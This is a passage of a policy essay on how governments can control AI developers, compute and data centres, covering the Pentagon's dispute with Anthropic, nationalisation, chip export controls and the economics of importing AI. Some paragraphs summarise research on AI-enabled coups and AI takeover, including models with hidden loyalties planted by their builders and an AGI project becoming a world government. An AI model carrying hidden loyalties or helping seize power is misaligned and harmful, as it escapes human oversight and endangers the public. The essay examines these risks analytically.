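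Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers subversion and deception, not a supplier's openly stated limits. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's demands and being called a security threat. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also faults the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat.

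The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Lin's ruling still protects Anthropic's other business with defence contractors and civilian agencies. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the September ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

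The Pentagon reasonably worries about depending on a supplier that might object halfway through an operation. One of its complaints was that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation abroad, though Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty. But the Pentagon can remove the uncertainty by buying from another supplier, and forbidding an aircraft maker to use Claude for its payroll does not make military operations safer.

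Anthropic could refuse because it had other customers and because a court acted quickly. By August, Lin's preliminary order had blocked the wider ban for more than five months. Anthropic estimated that without the order, the ban would have cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The Pentagon never got Anthropic to accept its terms, but it had other suppliers. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic.

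### A national project, or nationalisation

The government could bring the leading developers into a single project, as the Manhattan Project did with the scientists and companies that built the atomic bomb. The Defense Production Act lets companies cooperate under official supervision in ways that competition law might otherwise forbid, and Congress could provide the money. But merging the companies' research would require their consent or a new law. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which connects the Energy Department's supercomputers and scientific data with AI. It leaves the companies separate and privately owned.

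Nationalising AI developers would almost certainly require authorisation from Congress. In 1952 President Truman seized steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him because Congress had not authorised the seizure. President Wilson took over the railways in 1917 under a wartime law. Congress guaranteed the owners an income based on their recent earnings, and they got their railways back in 1920.

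The Constitution also requires "just compensation" for property the government takes, which usually means its market value. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that a chemical company's trade secrets could count as property under this rule, so a model's secret weights probably would too. At its November share price, Anthropic would cost about $1.5 trillion. If the government borrowed that amount at 4 per cent, it would pay $60 billion a year in interest, and Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter.

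A takeover at a fair price would do little to spread the wealth investors already expect AI to create, because the government would pay them for it in cash. The public would gain only if the company did better than its share price implied, and would lose if it did worse. Courts generally ignore a fall in value caused by the planned takeover. They would have more trouble with a government that cut a developer's profits through export bans and then offered to buy it cheaply.

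### Would any state let a company become dominant?

If a company built superhuman AI and wanted to stop anyone else from building a dangerous version, it would have to restrain every other developer and every army in the world, which would mean controlling their governments. Those governments seem unlikely to allow this while they still had police and soldiers and the company did not. People who imagine one company winning the race to AGI often treat governments as passive.

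Governments have usually tried to control technologies that could shift the balance of power. The United States took ownership of nearly all nuclear material in 1946. It was less successful at slowing the spread of missiles, and largely failed to restrict strong encryption. With AI developers, officials could start by informally asking each company to keep them updated, and mention export-control law if a company hesitated. The promises Anthropic made to government testers after the June shutdown already resemble this.

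This is a strong reason to doubt that a company could openly take power, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could get rich. A state that can stop a developer from threatening it may be happy to let the company earn enormous profits and pay tax on them.

Even the argument about power depends on officials noticing in time. If a developer uses its best model only inside the company, officials have no sale to block. In Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026), Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and won a seat in Congress in November, called METR's findings about faster AI research at Anthropic "very concerning." He said he had hoped Congress would act before the end of the year, but saw no sign that it would. Here a politician noticed, but the legislature was slow. A president can act within hours, as Trump's officials did in June, but only if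 someone tells him what to look for.

The people best placed to inform government officials often work for the developers. METR's assessment relied on data that Anthropic supplied and then largely withheld from the public. Anthropic has also promised compute for official testing. Officials who depend on a company for evidence and compute may struggle to judge whether it is telling them everything.

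Developers also try to influence the rules. OpenAI has proposed a federal law that would copy recent state rules and then stop states from making their own, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). Wiener's campaign received more than $3 million from Public First Action, a group that favours AI regulation and gets substantial funding from Anthropic. His opponents criticised this support, and Wiener replied that the group backed him because of his record. He wants a strong federal regulator and a mandatory kill switch, so it is not obvious that Anthropic's money bought leniency. But a large developer can accept expensive rules if they burden smaller rivals more.

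Finally, officials who seized a developer might not be able to make much use of it. They could copy the weights and run the model, since they would also have the chips. But a leading model goes out of date within months, and the government would need researchers to build the next one. Many researchers could afford to resign, and the Constitution forbids forced labour.

While people still do the most important parts of training, a government would find it much easier to stop a leading developer than to run one. If AI comes to do most AI research, a government that seized a developer's model weights and chips could continue the research with the cooperation of far fewer people. The same developments that could make a company dominant would therefore also make it a more valuable target for seizure.

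### Would public control spread power?

The case for public control starts with accountability, since voters can remove a president but have no say in who runs Anthropic. A public developer would not need to release a model early to please investors, and it could provide AI to schools or hospitals that pay little. If it replaced several competing companies, fewer teams could release something dangerous.

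Critics reply that a government already has an army, a police force and the power to tax, and that giving it the best AI as well would remove one of the few outside checks on it. One example of such a check is Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans. As a private company, Anthropic could refuse the government and go to court. The head of a state-owned laboratory could resign or complain, but the government could appoint someone more willing. A public laboratory might also improve its models more slowly, because it would have no rivals and would probably pay less.

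Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, researchers at Forethought, considered in 2024 whether Western countries should have only one AGI project. Merging the companies would end the race between them, but it might alarm China into moving faster. One site is easier to guard than five, but a site that holds everything is also a better target for spies. Hadshar and Davidson thought most of these effects could favor either option, and leaned against a single project mainly because of the power it would give whoever controlled it.

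Whether several developers are safer than one depends on which abuse of power seems more likely. Suppose a president needs every developer's help to rig an election, and each has a 20 per cent chance of agreeing. If there are three developers and they decide independently, the chance that all of them help is 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent. With one developer, it is 20 per cent. Now suppose instead that each developer has a 2 per cent chance of seizing power by itself. With three developers, the total risk is 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9 per cent, and with one it is 2 per cent. Merging the developers would therefore reduce the risk of a developer seizing power but greatly increase the risk of a rigged election. Real developers would not decide independently, since the same official could threaten all of them, so having several would protect against a rigged election less than in the first calculation.

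In 2025, Davidson, Hadshar and Lukas Finnveden studied how AI could help a small group stage a coup. A head of state could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse his orders with AI systems that obey only him. Someone who builds AI systems for the military could give them a hidden loyalty, or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan the takeover. Nationalisation would make the first route easier if the new laboratory answered directly to the head of state. It might not protect against hidden loyalties, because if every agency ran the same model, one person who tampered with it could compromise them all.

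A public developer would not have to answer to one person. Congress could put it under an independent board, as it did with the central bank, and let courts, legislators and the opposition's advisers use the same models as the president. Outside auditors could check the models for hidden loyalties. Davidson and his colleagues also want AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order. A private developer could train its models to do this today, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling may discourage it. The Pentagon might be able to exclude a developer for adding that safeguard if a company's ability to shape what its model refuses can count as a supply-chain risk regardless of motive.

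## Does it matter which country the data centres stand in?

In June 2026 the US government could switch off two hosted models with a letter because Anthropic's managers had to obey American law. But a hosted model also needs a building, electricity and chips, and these may be in another country with its own police and courts. Location matters a lot to that country, which often has no other way to control the system. It matters less to the United States, whose companies train the leading models, design most of the chips and own most of the world's AI computing power.

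### Who has a hold on a data centre?

International law gives a government two main grounds for claiming authority over a data centre, according to *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026). The territorial principle lets a state govern what happens on its soil, and the nationality principle lets it give orders to its citizens and companies abroad. So if Microsoft runs a data centre in Malaysia, both the Malaysian and American governments have a claim. The United States and China each have laws that require their companies to hand over data on request, wherever they store it.

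A country can have a legal claim over the data centres on its soil without controlling them. If two governments give a company opposite orders, the outcome depends on which one can hurt the company more. The developer's home country and the countries that supply the chips also have leverage.

| Government | What it can do | What it would struggle to do |
|---|---|---|
| Host of the building | Cut the power, arrest staff, seize the hardware | Run the developer's model without its help |
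| Home of the operator | Order the operator to close accounts, hand over data or leave | Protect the building |
| Home of the developer | Order the developer to withdraw the model or delete its weights | Stop the host from using the chips for something else |
| Home of a chip supplier | Block new chips and spare parts | Take back chips already delivered |

An operator can disable a site from abroad by revoking the passwords and encryption keys that its machines need, but it may not be able to disable the chips themselves. In 2025, after Chinese officials questioned Nvidia about possible back doors, the company said that its chips had no kill switch. Members of Congress have proposed requiring exported chips to report their location, which would help to catch smugglers but would not disable the chips.

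Companies can also act without orders from any government. Segal warns in *The AI Balance of Power* that they could cut weaker states off from computing power or models in a dispute over tax or content moderation.

### An American model in Abu Dhabi

Suppose an American developer rents Nvidia chips in Abu Dhabi from an American cloud company and uses them to serve customers around the Gulf. The Emirati government can stop the service by cutting the power. The US government can order either company to stop it. Either company can also stop it on its own, the developer by deleting its weights and the cloud company by locking the developer out.

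The Emirati government, the cloud company, the US government and the local utility could each stop an AI service hosted in Abu Dhabi, but none of them can keep it running alone. If Emirati police occupied the building and left the electricity on, the cloud company's staff in Seattle could still revoke the keys. The US government can't make an Emirati utility supply power. If each of the four had a 5 per cent chance of stopping the service in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 per cent.

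The developer could still serve the same customers from Europe, with a slightly longer delay, if it had spare chips there. The Emirati government could try to block the connection. So the host government can deny the service to people in its own territory, but it can't stop the model from running elsewhere.

Obtaining the weights is harder than stopping the service. The chips hold a usable copy in memory while the model runs, but a careful developer encrypts the copy on the disks and keeps the key abroad. Police who unplugged the machines and took them away would erase the copy in memory and be unable to read the one on the disks. They would have a better chance if they tampered with the machines while they were running, recruited an employee or hacked the developer. Some newer chips can also encrypt data in memory, which makes tampering harder but probably not impossible for a capable intelligence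 service. The US government could demand the weights from the developer at home instead of seeking them in Abu Dhabi, though the developer might fight the demand in court.

If the Emirati government seized the hardware, it would still gain a lot of computing power and could run an open-weight model on it the same week.

If a local company such as G42, the leading Emirati AI firm, ran the site instead, the US government could no longer give the operator direct orders, and more people who answer to the host government would have physical access to the machines. But the US government could still restrict the developer and the supply of new chips.

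### Where the chips are and who owns them

*AI Compute Sovereignty*, by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, divides the question of who has "compute sovereignty" in much the same way. It asks how much AI computing power is on a country's territory, and what nationality the data centres' owners and the chip companies are. The researchers studied nine public cloud companies with about 70 per cent of the world market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that they counted 225 cloud regions, or clusters of linked data centres. AI chips were available in 132 of these, spread over 33 countries, so most countries had no AI chips in the regions counted. Chips suitable for training models were available in 24 countries. The count covers only public clouds, though, and treats small and huge clusters equally.

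Estimates that allow for size show how far American reach extends beyond American territory.

| Measure | American share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity of large cloud companies' data centres, by location | 54% | 2025 |
| Performance of clusters of AI chips | About 75% | May 2025 |
| AI computing power owned by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 71% | End of 2025 |
| Value of data centre projects outside the United States that American companies operate | 48% | Up to 2024 |

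Richardson and colleagues take the 54 per cent from the market research firm Synergy. This figure is lower than Segal's 75 per cent partly because it covers ordinary cloud computing as well as AI. China had about 15 per cent of cluster performance. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) gives the same two shares for 2025–26 and puts the European Union below 5 per cent.

The ownership figure comes from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which found that the five companies' share had risen from 63 per cent in early 2024. The source does not record where the chips are, and American cloud companies often build abroad. The source also counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so the operator and the developer in the Abu Dhabi example would usually be separate companies.

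The last row of the table comes from Richardson and colleagues' own survey of 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth about $360 billion. American companies operated only 18 per cent of the projects, but these tended to be the expensive ones. Combining this with the share located in the United States gives the American government a possible legal claim over

0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 ≈ 76 per cent

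of the world's computing capacity. For projects with a reported AI use, the same method gives about 80 per cent. The calculation assumes that a dollar buys as much computing power everywhere. The survey also probably misses many Chinese projects, and it could not identify an operator for 36 per cent of the investment. Its data end in 2024, before much of the current building boom, so 76 per cent is a rough guide.

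Building at home has therefore given most countries less control than their governments hoped. Local companies were confirmed as operators of only 11 per cent of the investment in the survey. Every AI project that disclosed its chips used American designs. American companies now sell "sovereign" services that keep data and models inside a customer's borders, but Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that these often change the form of a country's dependence on foreign suppliers without ending it. For instance, a ministry might hold its own encryption keys but still need an American company for new chips and software.

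### Does the host gain power once the building is up?

In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon described how a foreign company loses bargaining power after it builds something it can't move. Suppose a company is choosing between two countries for a $10 billion copper mine, and both offer a 10 per cent tax rate. Once built, the mine earns $2 billion a year after running costs. If the host country then raises the tax to 70 per cent, the company will keep running the mine, because the $600 million a year left after tax is better than nothing. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain, since the original terms become obsolete once the company has invested.

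Chile nationalised its largest copper mines that same year, and many oil producers took over foreign companies' fields during the 1970s. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) draws lessons about AI from the fight over oil. Like a mine or an oil field, a data centre is expensive and hard to move, so its host country might expect to gain power in the same way.

A mine contains most of its value on the day it opens, but a data centre needs new chips throughout its life. If the operator replaces them every four years, a site that lasts 20 years will use five generations of chips. A government that seized the site would get only the chips already installed and would have to persuade someone to sell it later generations. If the seized chips lost 30 per cent of their value each year, they would be worth about a quarter of their original price after four years. Each time the chips need replacing,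 the foreign suppliers recover some of the bargaining power they lost when the data centre was built.

The developer can also delete its weights before the police arrive and move its work to another country. Moving is hard when chips are scarce, as they were in 2026. A developer that already used every chip it could rent would have to cut off some customers to keep serving those in the Gulf.

The host country has a stronger position over the land, the grid connection and the power stations, which last longer than the chips. The complex planned in Abu Dhabi would need 5 gigawatts, more than twice the output of the Hoover Dam. A company that depended on that much power could not quickly find it elsewhere, so the host could raise the price of electricity even if it had no control over the chips.

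Vernon's argument also applies better if the next few years are decisive. A government that expected AI to transform military power by 2029 might not care that nobody would sell it chips in 2031, so seizing a large site would look more attractive to it than to a government hoping for steady investment.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* argues that foreign companies and governments would hesitate to restrict a continent's access to AI if that continent already owned much of the world's compute. This seems right if others have to rent compute from the continent, but Europe's current share is probably too small to deter anyone.

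### American controls on chips

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration extended restrictions to most of the world through the diffusion rule. About 18 close allies could buy chips freely, countries such as China and Russia could buy almost none, and everyone else faced limits. An American cloud company could get a general permit to build abroad if it kept at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and put no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside the group of allies. Under the rule, access to AI would have depended mainly on location.

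The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. It kept the controls on China and began negotiating with other countries one at a time. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai think this is moving towards a worldwide licensing system, in which a country may need White House approval to build important data centres or train its own leading models. They work in a country the controls target, but the Gulf deals fit their description.

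The United Arab Emirates spent years lobbying for chips. According to the Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026), the Trump administration eventually gave it the same access as European countries. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to each buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting conditions.

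The largest project has moved slowly despite this access. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, a campus in Abu Dhabi, were due to open in 2026, according to TechRound. OpenAI was supposed to be the first tenant of the wider complex and eventually take a fifth of its capacity, but the Journal reported in September that OpenAI had not signed a lease. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, which tracks the site by satellite, showed two partly built buildings and no computers running as of August.

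Chip controls weaken once chips leave the factory, because buyers can resell them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. Trade records show one sign of this smuggling: China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

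Controls can still raise costs and slow a rival down even when some developers evade them. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, says the controls have helped keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead, even though Chinese developers find ways around the restrictions. Smuggled chips also come without the manufacturer's support and may be hard to replace.

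### China's draft rules on models abroad

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large models, agents and computing clusters. Under the draft, a Chinese developer would need permission to install a restricted model on servers abroad, but not to let foreigners use the same model through a website, an app or a programming interface. Xie and Huang (2026) report in *Commerce Ministry Explains Revision of the Export Catalogue* that the distinction depends on whether the technology itself leaves the country.

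A model would count as restricted if it met any one of several conditions. *No Running Away Now* (Rong, 2026), an article for a Chinese magazine, lists three: training with at least 10²⁶ calculations, having at least 2 trillion weights, or ranking among the world's ten most capable models. The abandoned American rule would have controlled the weights of closed models above the same 10²⁶ threshold.

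Under the rules, a Chinese company that put a restricted model in its own data centre abroad could get a licence automatically, while one that put the model in a foreign company's data centre would face a fuller review. Chinese officials would therefore consider who operates a data centre as well as where it is, which makes sense if they worry that someone else will copy the weights.

The draft also exempts technology that is already public and would give automatic licences for open releases. Rong expects DeepSeek V4 Pro to be exempt because its weights are public, even though it ranks in the top ten. The controls would cover Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 because it is closed and over the size limit.

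The public could comment until 15 November. Until a final list takes effect, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) requires companies to register before they sell or license a listed technology abroad or come under foreign ownership. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

China had already shown that moving abroad may not free a company from Chinese control. Manus, which had developed an AI agent in China, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. That December Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced that it would buy Manus for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. The Chinese government forbade the purchase in April 2026, and in August Manus announced that it was independent again. Rong thinks the case helped bring about the new controls.

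The Chinese draft and the American order of June 2026 define an export in nearly opposite ways. The American order covered foreigners who merely used a model on Anthropic's servers, whereas China's draft does not cover such use and focuses on where the weights go. If both approaches lasted, an Emirati bank's access to an American model might depend on its employees' nationality, while its access to a Chinese one might depend on whose computers it ran on. The Chinese position could change, though. AsiaOne reports that in July officials had discussed restricting foreigners' access to the most advanced models too.

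### Data centres as military targets

A government with no legal claim on a data centre can still destroy it. In early March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near a facility in Bahrain and damaged it. AWS reported structural damage, lost power and water damage from firefighting, as quoted in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026).

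Cloud companies divide each region into "availability zones", separate groups of data centres, so that customers can keep running if one fails. The damage in Bahrain spread across several zones, and the whole region went offline in April. On 15 September AWS announced that it could not recover any data stored only in Bahrain, or in one of its three Emirati zones. Most customers had already moved elsewhere, using backups where they had them.

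In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards announced that they had destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). AWS has confirmed that the region's data was lost but has not confirmed the Guards' account of how. The Next Web reports that the Guards also released satellite footage of the Stargate campus and named it as a potential target. There is no good evidence that anyone has hit it.

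The strikes damaged ordinary cloud services, and no developer is known to have lost a model in them. Developers keep copies of their weights in several places, so bombing one site would rarely destroy a model. It could destroy the chips, which are harder to replace. A campus with a large part of a developer's computing power would be a much more valuable target than the sites Iran hit.

Investors have not abandoned the Gulf. Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (March 2026) reports that analysts expected businesses to spread their data over more countries, with Europe gaining. *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war*, by Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues, describes Gulf states continuing construction. But a host country that can't protect a site has less bargaining power. A developer may ask for lower electricity prices to make up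 for the risk, or for air defences, which cost far more than fencing.

### When the weights are public

All of these controls depend on keeping the weights away from someone, which is impossible once a developer publishes them. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that the American rule on exporting weights, which the Commerce Department does not currently enforce, did not cover open-weight models because nobody could contain them after publication.

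Running a published model takes fewer chips than training one. A model with 2 trillion weights, stored at half a byte each, needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory. Holding the weights takes 13 of Nvidia's older H100 chips or four of the newer B300s, and the computation needs some additional memory. One server with eight B300s would be enough. A hospital, a criminal gang or a small country's intelligence service could buy or rent such a server in any of dozens of countries, and officials who count shipments in the tens of thousands would be unlikely to notice.

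Serving a published model to millions of people takes many servers, so chip controls can still limit how widely a country uses it. They can also slow the training of a better one. But they can't reserve the published model for the countries its developer, or its developer's government, would have chosen. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, so the location of data centres lets governments control access to the newest models for about that long, unless developers stop publishing their strongest work.

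## What can countries without leading AI developers secure?

Most countries have neither a leading AI developer nor many AI chips, so they will have to import transformative AI, much as they import oil or aircraft. Whether they gain depends on how much of the benefit the foreign seller takes and whether it keeps selling to them.

### How a more productive country can end up poorer

Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, model a country that buys all its AI from one foreign company. Firms in one part of its economy can use AI. The rest of the economy, which might include restaurants and care homes, relies on people. The seller charges each firm a fixed access fee and a usage fee for each unit the firm produces. Firms that adopt AI no longer need less-skilled workers, who crowd into the rest of the economy. Each extra worker there adds less than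 the one before, so wages fall.

Suppose AI lets the country's firms do without workers who together cost $100 million a year, and those workers find new jobs that pay $85 million a year in total.

| | Seller charges $20 million | Seller charges $90 million |
|---|---|---|
| Firms' saving before fees | +$100 million | +$100 million |
| Fees sent abroad | −$20 million | −$90 million |
| Displaced workers' lost wages | −$15 million | −$15 million |
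| Change in national income | +$65 million | −$5 million |

The country is more productive in both cases, because its firms produce as much as before and the displaced workers add $85 million of other work. But at the higher fee, $90 million leaves the country. The firms still adopt AI because they save $10 million, and none of them bears the cost of the fall in wages.

The cost of rehiring the displaced workers limits what the seller can charge. They would return to their old jobs for a little over $85 million, so a seller charging $90 million would lose its customers if rehiring were easy. Athey and Scott Morton include this limit in their model and call it the adoption frontier. A monopolist typically charges right up to it. In practice, an insurer that has closed its claims department can't reopen it cheaply, so the seller can charge more.

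Even with this limit, the country in the model can lose, because the access fee drives some domestic firms out of business and leaves customers with fewer products to choose from. The overall effect is

welfare with AI / welfare without AI = (c₀ / c₁)^α × (F / (F + φ))^(α / (σ − 1)) × (Y₁ / Y₀)

where c is the cost of making one unit before and after AI, α is the share of spending that goes to the firms that can use AI, F is a firm's existing fixed cost, φ is the access fee, σ measures how readily customers switch between products, and Y is national income. Suppose α is 0.5 and σ is 3. If AI cuts unit costs by 12 per cent, the access fee adds a quarter to fixed costs and national income falls by 4 per cent, the three factors are about 1.07, 0.95 and 0.96. People end up roughly 3 per cent worse off, although production has become cheaper.

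Raising the price of AI would not necessarily help displaced workers. In many economic models, some jobs return when machines become more expensive. But in Athey and Scott Morton's model, a firm either uses AI or doesn't, so a slightly higher fee raises consumer prices without restoring any jobs, which they call a "double harm."

A government may achieve little by capping only one of the fees, so it has to regulate both. Suppose 100 firms each save $1 million with AI and pay $850,000 in usage fees and $50,000 for access. If the government caps the usage rate so that each of these firms pays $300,000 for usage, the seller can raise the access fee to $600,000 and still collect $90 million. For a firm half the size, which saves $500,000, total fees would rise from $475,000 to $750,000, so it would stop using AI.

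The model has only one seller, whereas in 2026 several developers were cutting prices to compete for customers, so it is a better guide to what could happen if one developer pulled far ahead. Governments can also reduce workers' losses. If training or public hiring in health care cut the loss in the example from $15 million to $5 million, the country would gain $5 million even at the higher fee, not counting the cost of the programme.

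### Keeping the fees down

No regulator has yet tried a price cap. It would cost a government little to introduce, but it could not force a developer to keep selling in the country. A developer with spare chips would rather earn $30 million than nothing, but one that was short of chips could use them to serve customers elsewhere at full price.

A tax can recover some of the fees. If the seller already charges as much as firms will pay, it cannot pass the tax on to them. If competition has pushed its price down to cost, it has to pass the tax on, and domestic firms pay it. On 31 July 2026 Poland published a draft 3 per cent tax on what the largest technology companies earn there from certain digital services. Rzeczpospolita's *Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji chce nowego podatku. Budżet ma zyskać na nim miliardy* (2026) reports expected revenue of about 31.7 billion zloty, or roughly $9 billion, over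 ten years. Such taxes usually target online advertising and marketplaces, so a government might have to extend them to cover AI. At 3 per cent, the tax would recover $2.7 million of the $90 million in the example, about half of what the country loses.

American retaliation could cost a country far more than a digital services tax raises. In June President Trump threatened an immediate 100 per cent tariff on all goods from any country that introduced one (CBS News, *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax*). Canada and Turkey have given way to American pressure over such taxes, while France, Italy, Austria and the United Kingdom levy them (Rzeczpospolita, *Polska idzie śladem Francji i Wielkiej Brytanii*, 2026). Countries might be safer acting together. CEO Magazyn Polska's *Podatek cyfrowy UE* (2026) reports that in November António Costa, the president of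 the European Council, proposed a 3 per cent tax for the whole European Union, but EU leaders ended the month without agreeing on the budget it would help to fund.

Open-weight models may do more to hold prices down than either a cap or a tax. ORF Middle East, a research centre, considers Chinese open-weight models good enough for most business work at a fraction of the price of American ones. If such a model would save the firms in the example $70 million and cost $10 million to run, they could gain $60 million without the foreign seller. The seller could then charge them at most $40 million for its own model, which saves them $100 million. The country would gain $45 million even if nobody used the open-weight model.

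Relying on these models also has drawbacks. Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives* that they lag behind the best systems and that Chinese developers might stop publishing them once other countries depend on them. The lag would matter most to users such as a bank attacked by criminals with a better model.

Countries could also buy AI jointly. Public authorities in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea commit part of their public spending to AI suppliers from one another's countries. Nobody had done this by late 2026. The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would require public buyers to consider more than price, but not to buy jointly. Countries that did so would probably pay more than the cheapest supplier charges, and they might annoy the United States. The State Department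 drafted a letter, which it may never have sent, telling members of Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing AI supply chains, that they could not also join "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations.

### Owning some of the machines, or the companies

More than 60 countries have national AI strategies, but only a handful have backed them with money for their own computing power, according to the World Economic Forum's *Beyond self-reliance* (2026). In July the EU invited bids to build up to seven large AI data centres, called gigafactories. It hopes to combine up to €10 billion of public money with at least €20 billion from investors. According to Brookings, five American companies expect to spend over $700 billion in 2026 alone, and the first gigafactories will probably not open until mid-2028.

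Japan has a narrower aim. Noetra, a venture with 44 investors, is developing models for robots and factories, where Japanese companies have data that American developers lack. It plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips. Renting them at $4.90 an hour each, the price analysts expected in May, would cost about $1.2 billion a year. The US government could still block access to the next generation of chips.

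Leicht thinks countries that try to build their own leading models will fail slowly and expensively. His more persuasive worry is that, after spending hundreds of millions on a national developer, a government may push local firms and ministries to use the developer's products even if foreign rivals have better ones.

Buying shares in the leading developers is easier. In February 2026 Singapore's state investment fund GIC helped lead a funding round that valued Anthropic at $380 billion, a quarter of its value when it went public in November. A country that provides 1 per cent of a developer's sales and owns 1 per cent of its shares gets back, in effect, the profit on its own fees. At Anthropic's November price, a 1 per cent stake would cost $15 billion. That price already reflects the profits investors expect, so the shares would mainly insure the country against profits being even higher.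 They would not give it control, because Anthropic's founders have kept most of the votes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed opening AI companies to investors worldwide.

### Who could cut a country off?

Segal, of the Council on Foreign Relations (an American research organisation), says technology companies now have some of the power of states and warns that they could therefore cut off weaker countries. If AI also speeds up its own development, countries that fall behind may never catch up and so remain dependent.

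Companies have withdrawn services before. In 2023 Meta blocked news on Facebook in Canada rather than pay publishers under a new law. An AI developer that cut off a whole country would lose all its sales there, and a rival could take its customers. A threat to withdraw is therefore most believable in a small market or when only one developer has the model the country needs.

The developer's home government can also cut off access to rival developers. The American order of June 2026 shut out institutions in fifteen partner countries less than two weeks after Anthropic had given them access to Mythos. The government also temporarily stopped OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that the danger depends on how fast AI improves and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best models and cheap alternatives. If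 progress is fast and the gap is large, the United States will have both a reason and the means to ration its best models.

The gap also determines how much firms would lose if they were cut off. When the seller in the example charges $20 million, firms gain $80 million a year. If they lost access but could switch to the open-weight model, they would still gain $60 million. Without that model, they would have to hire people to do the work again, and those people might have forgotten how to do it or never learned.

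Leicht distinguishes a complete cut-off from two milder risks. A seller might raise its prices, which a country can limit by staying able to switch suppliers. A seller might also ration its service when chips are scarce. Countries can't stockpile AI as they do oil, but they can buy from several developers with data centres in different places. To prepare for a complete cut-off, he recommends a small, secure national system for defence and a shared fallback developer, such as France's Mistral. He considers a complete cut-off unlikely because it would ruin the exporting country's reputation as a supplier. The June order is evidence that the United States will take that risk, though so far it has done so only briefly.

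Governments can also offer developers something they need. Leicht told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that a country able to build a gigawatt data centre in one to two years could ask developers for the same access to their models that American customers get. That is plausible while chips and power are scarce, but a developer's promise does not bind the US government.

### What could they threaten in return?

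Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers an extreme case in which AI improves itself so quickly that the first project to build AGI might get far enough ahead to become, in effect, a world government. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to get there, because its own government could watch it and take it over, while a government-run project would have no such authority above it. Other countries might still keep a balance of power by demanding the model's weights and threatening war, or the loss of parts that chip factories need, if they were refused.

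A threat of war over access to a model would be hard to believe in ordinary times, because few countries could seriously hurt the United States and many of those that want its models also rely on its protection. The threat would be more believable from a nuclear-armed government that expected to lose its independence anyway, but that situation would be dangerous for everyone. Forethought warns that frightened outsiders might steal model weights, neglect safety or attack data centres.

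Only a few countries could credibly threaten to withhold supplies needed for AI chips. The Netherlands has ASML, which makes lithography machines, South Korea makes much of the memory in AI chips, Japan supplies materials, and Taiwan manufactures the most advanced chips. If South Korea stopped shipping memory, production of new AI chips could stall within months. A ban on new lithography machines would take years to have much effect, because existing factories would keep running. Neither would disable the chips already in American data centres, so both could come too late if the decisive advances took less than a year.

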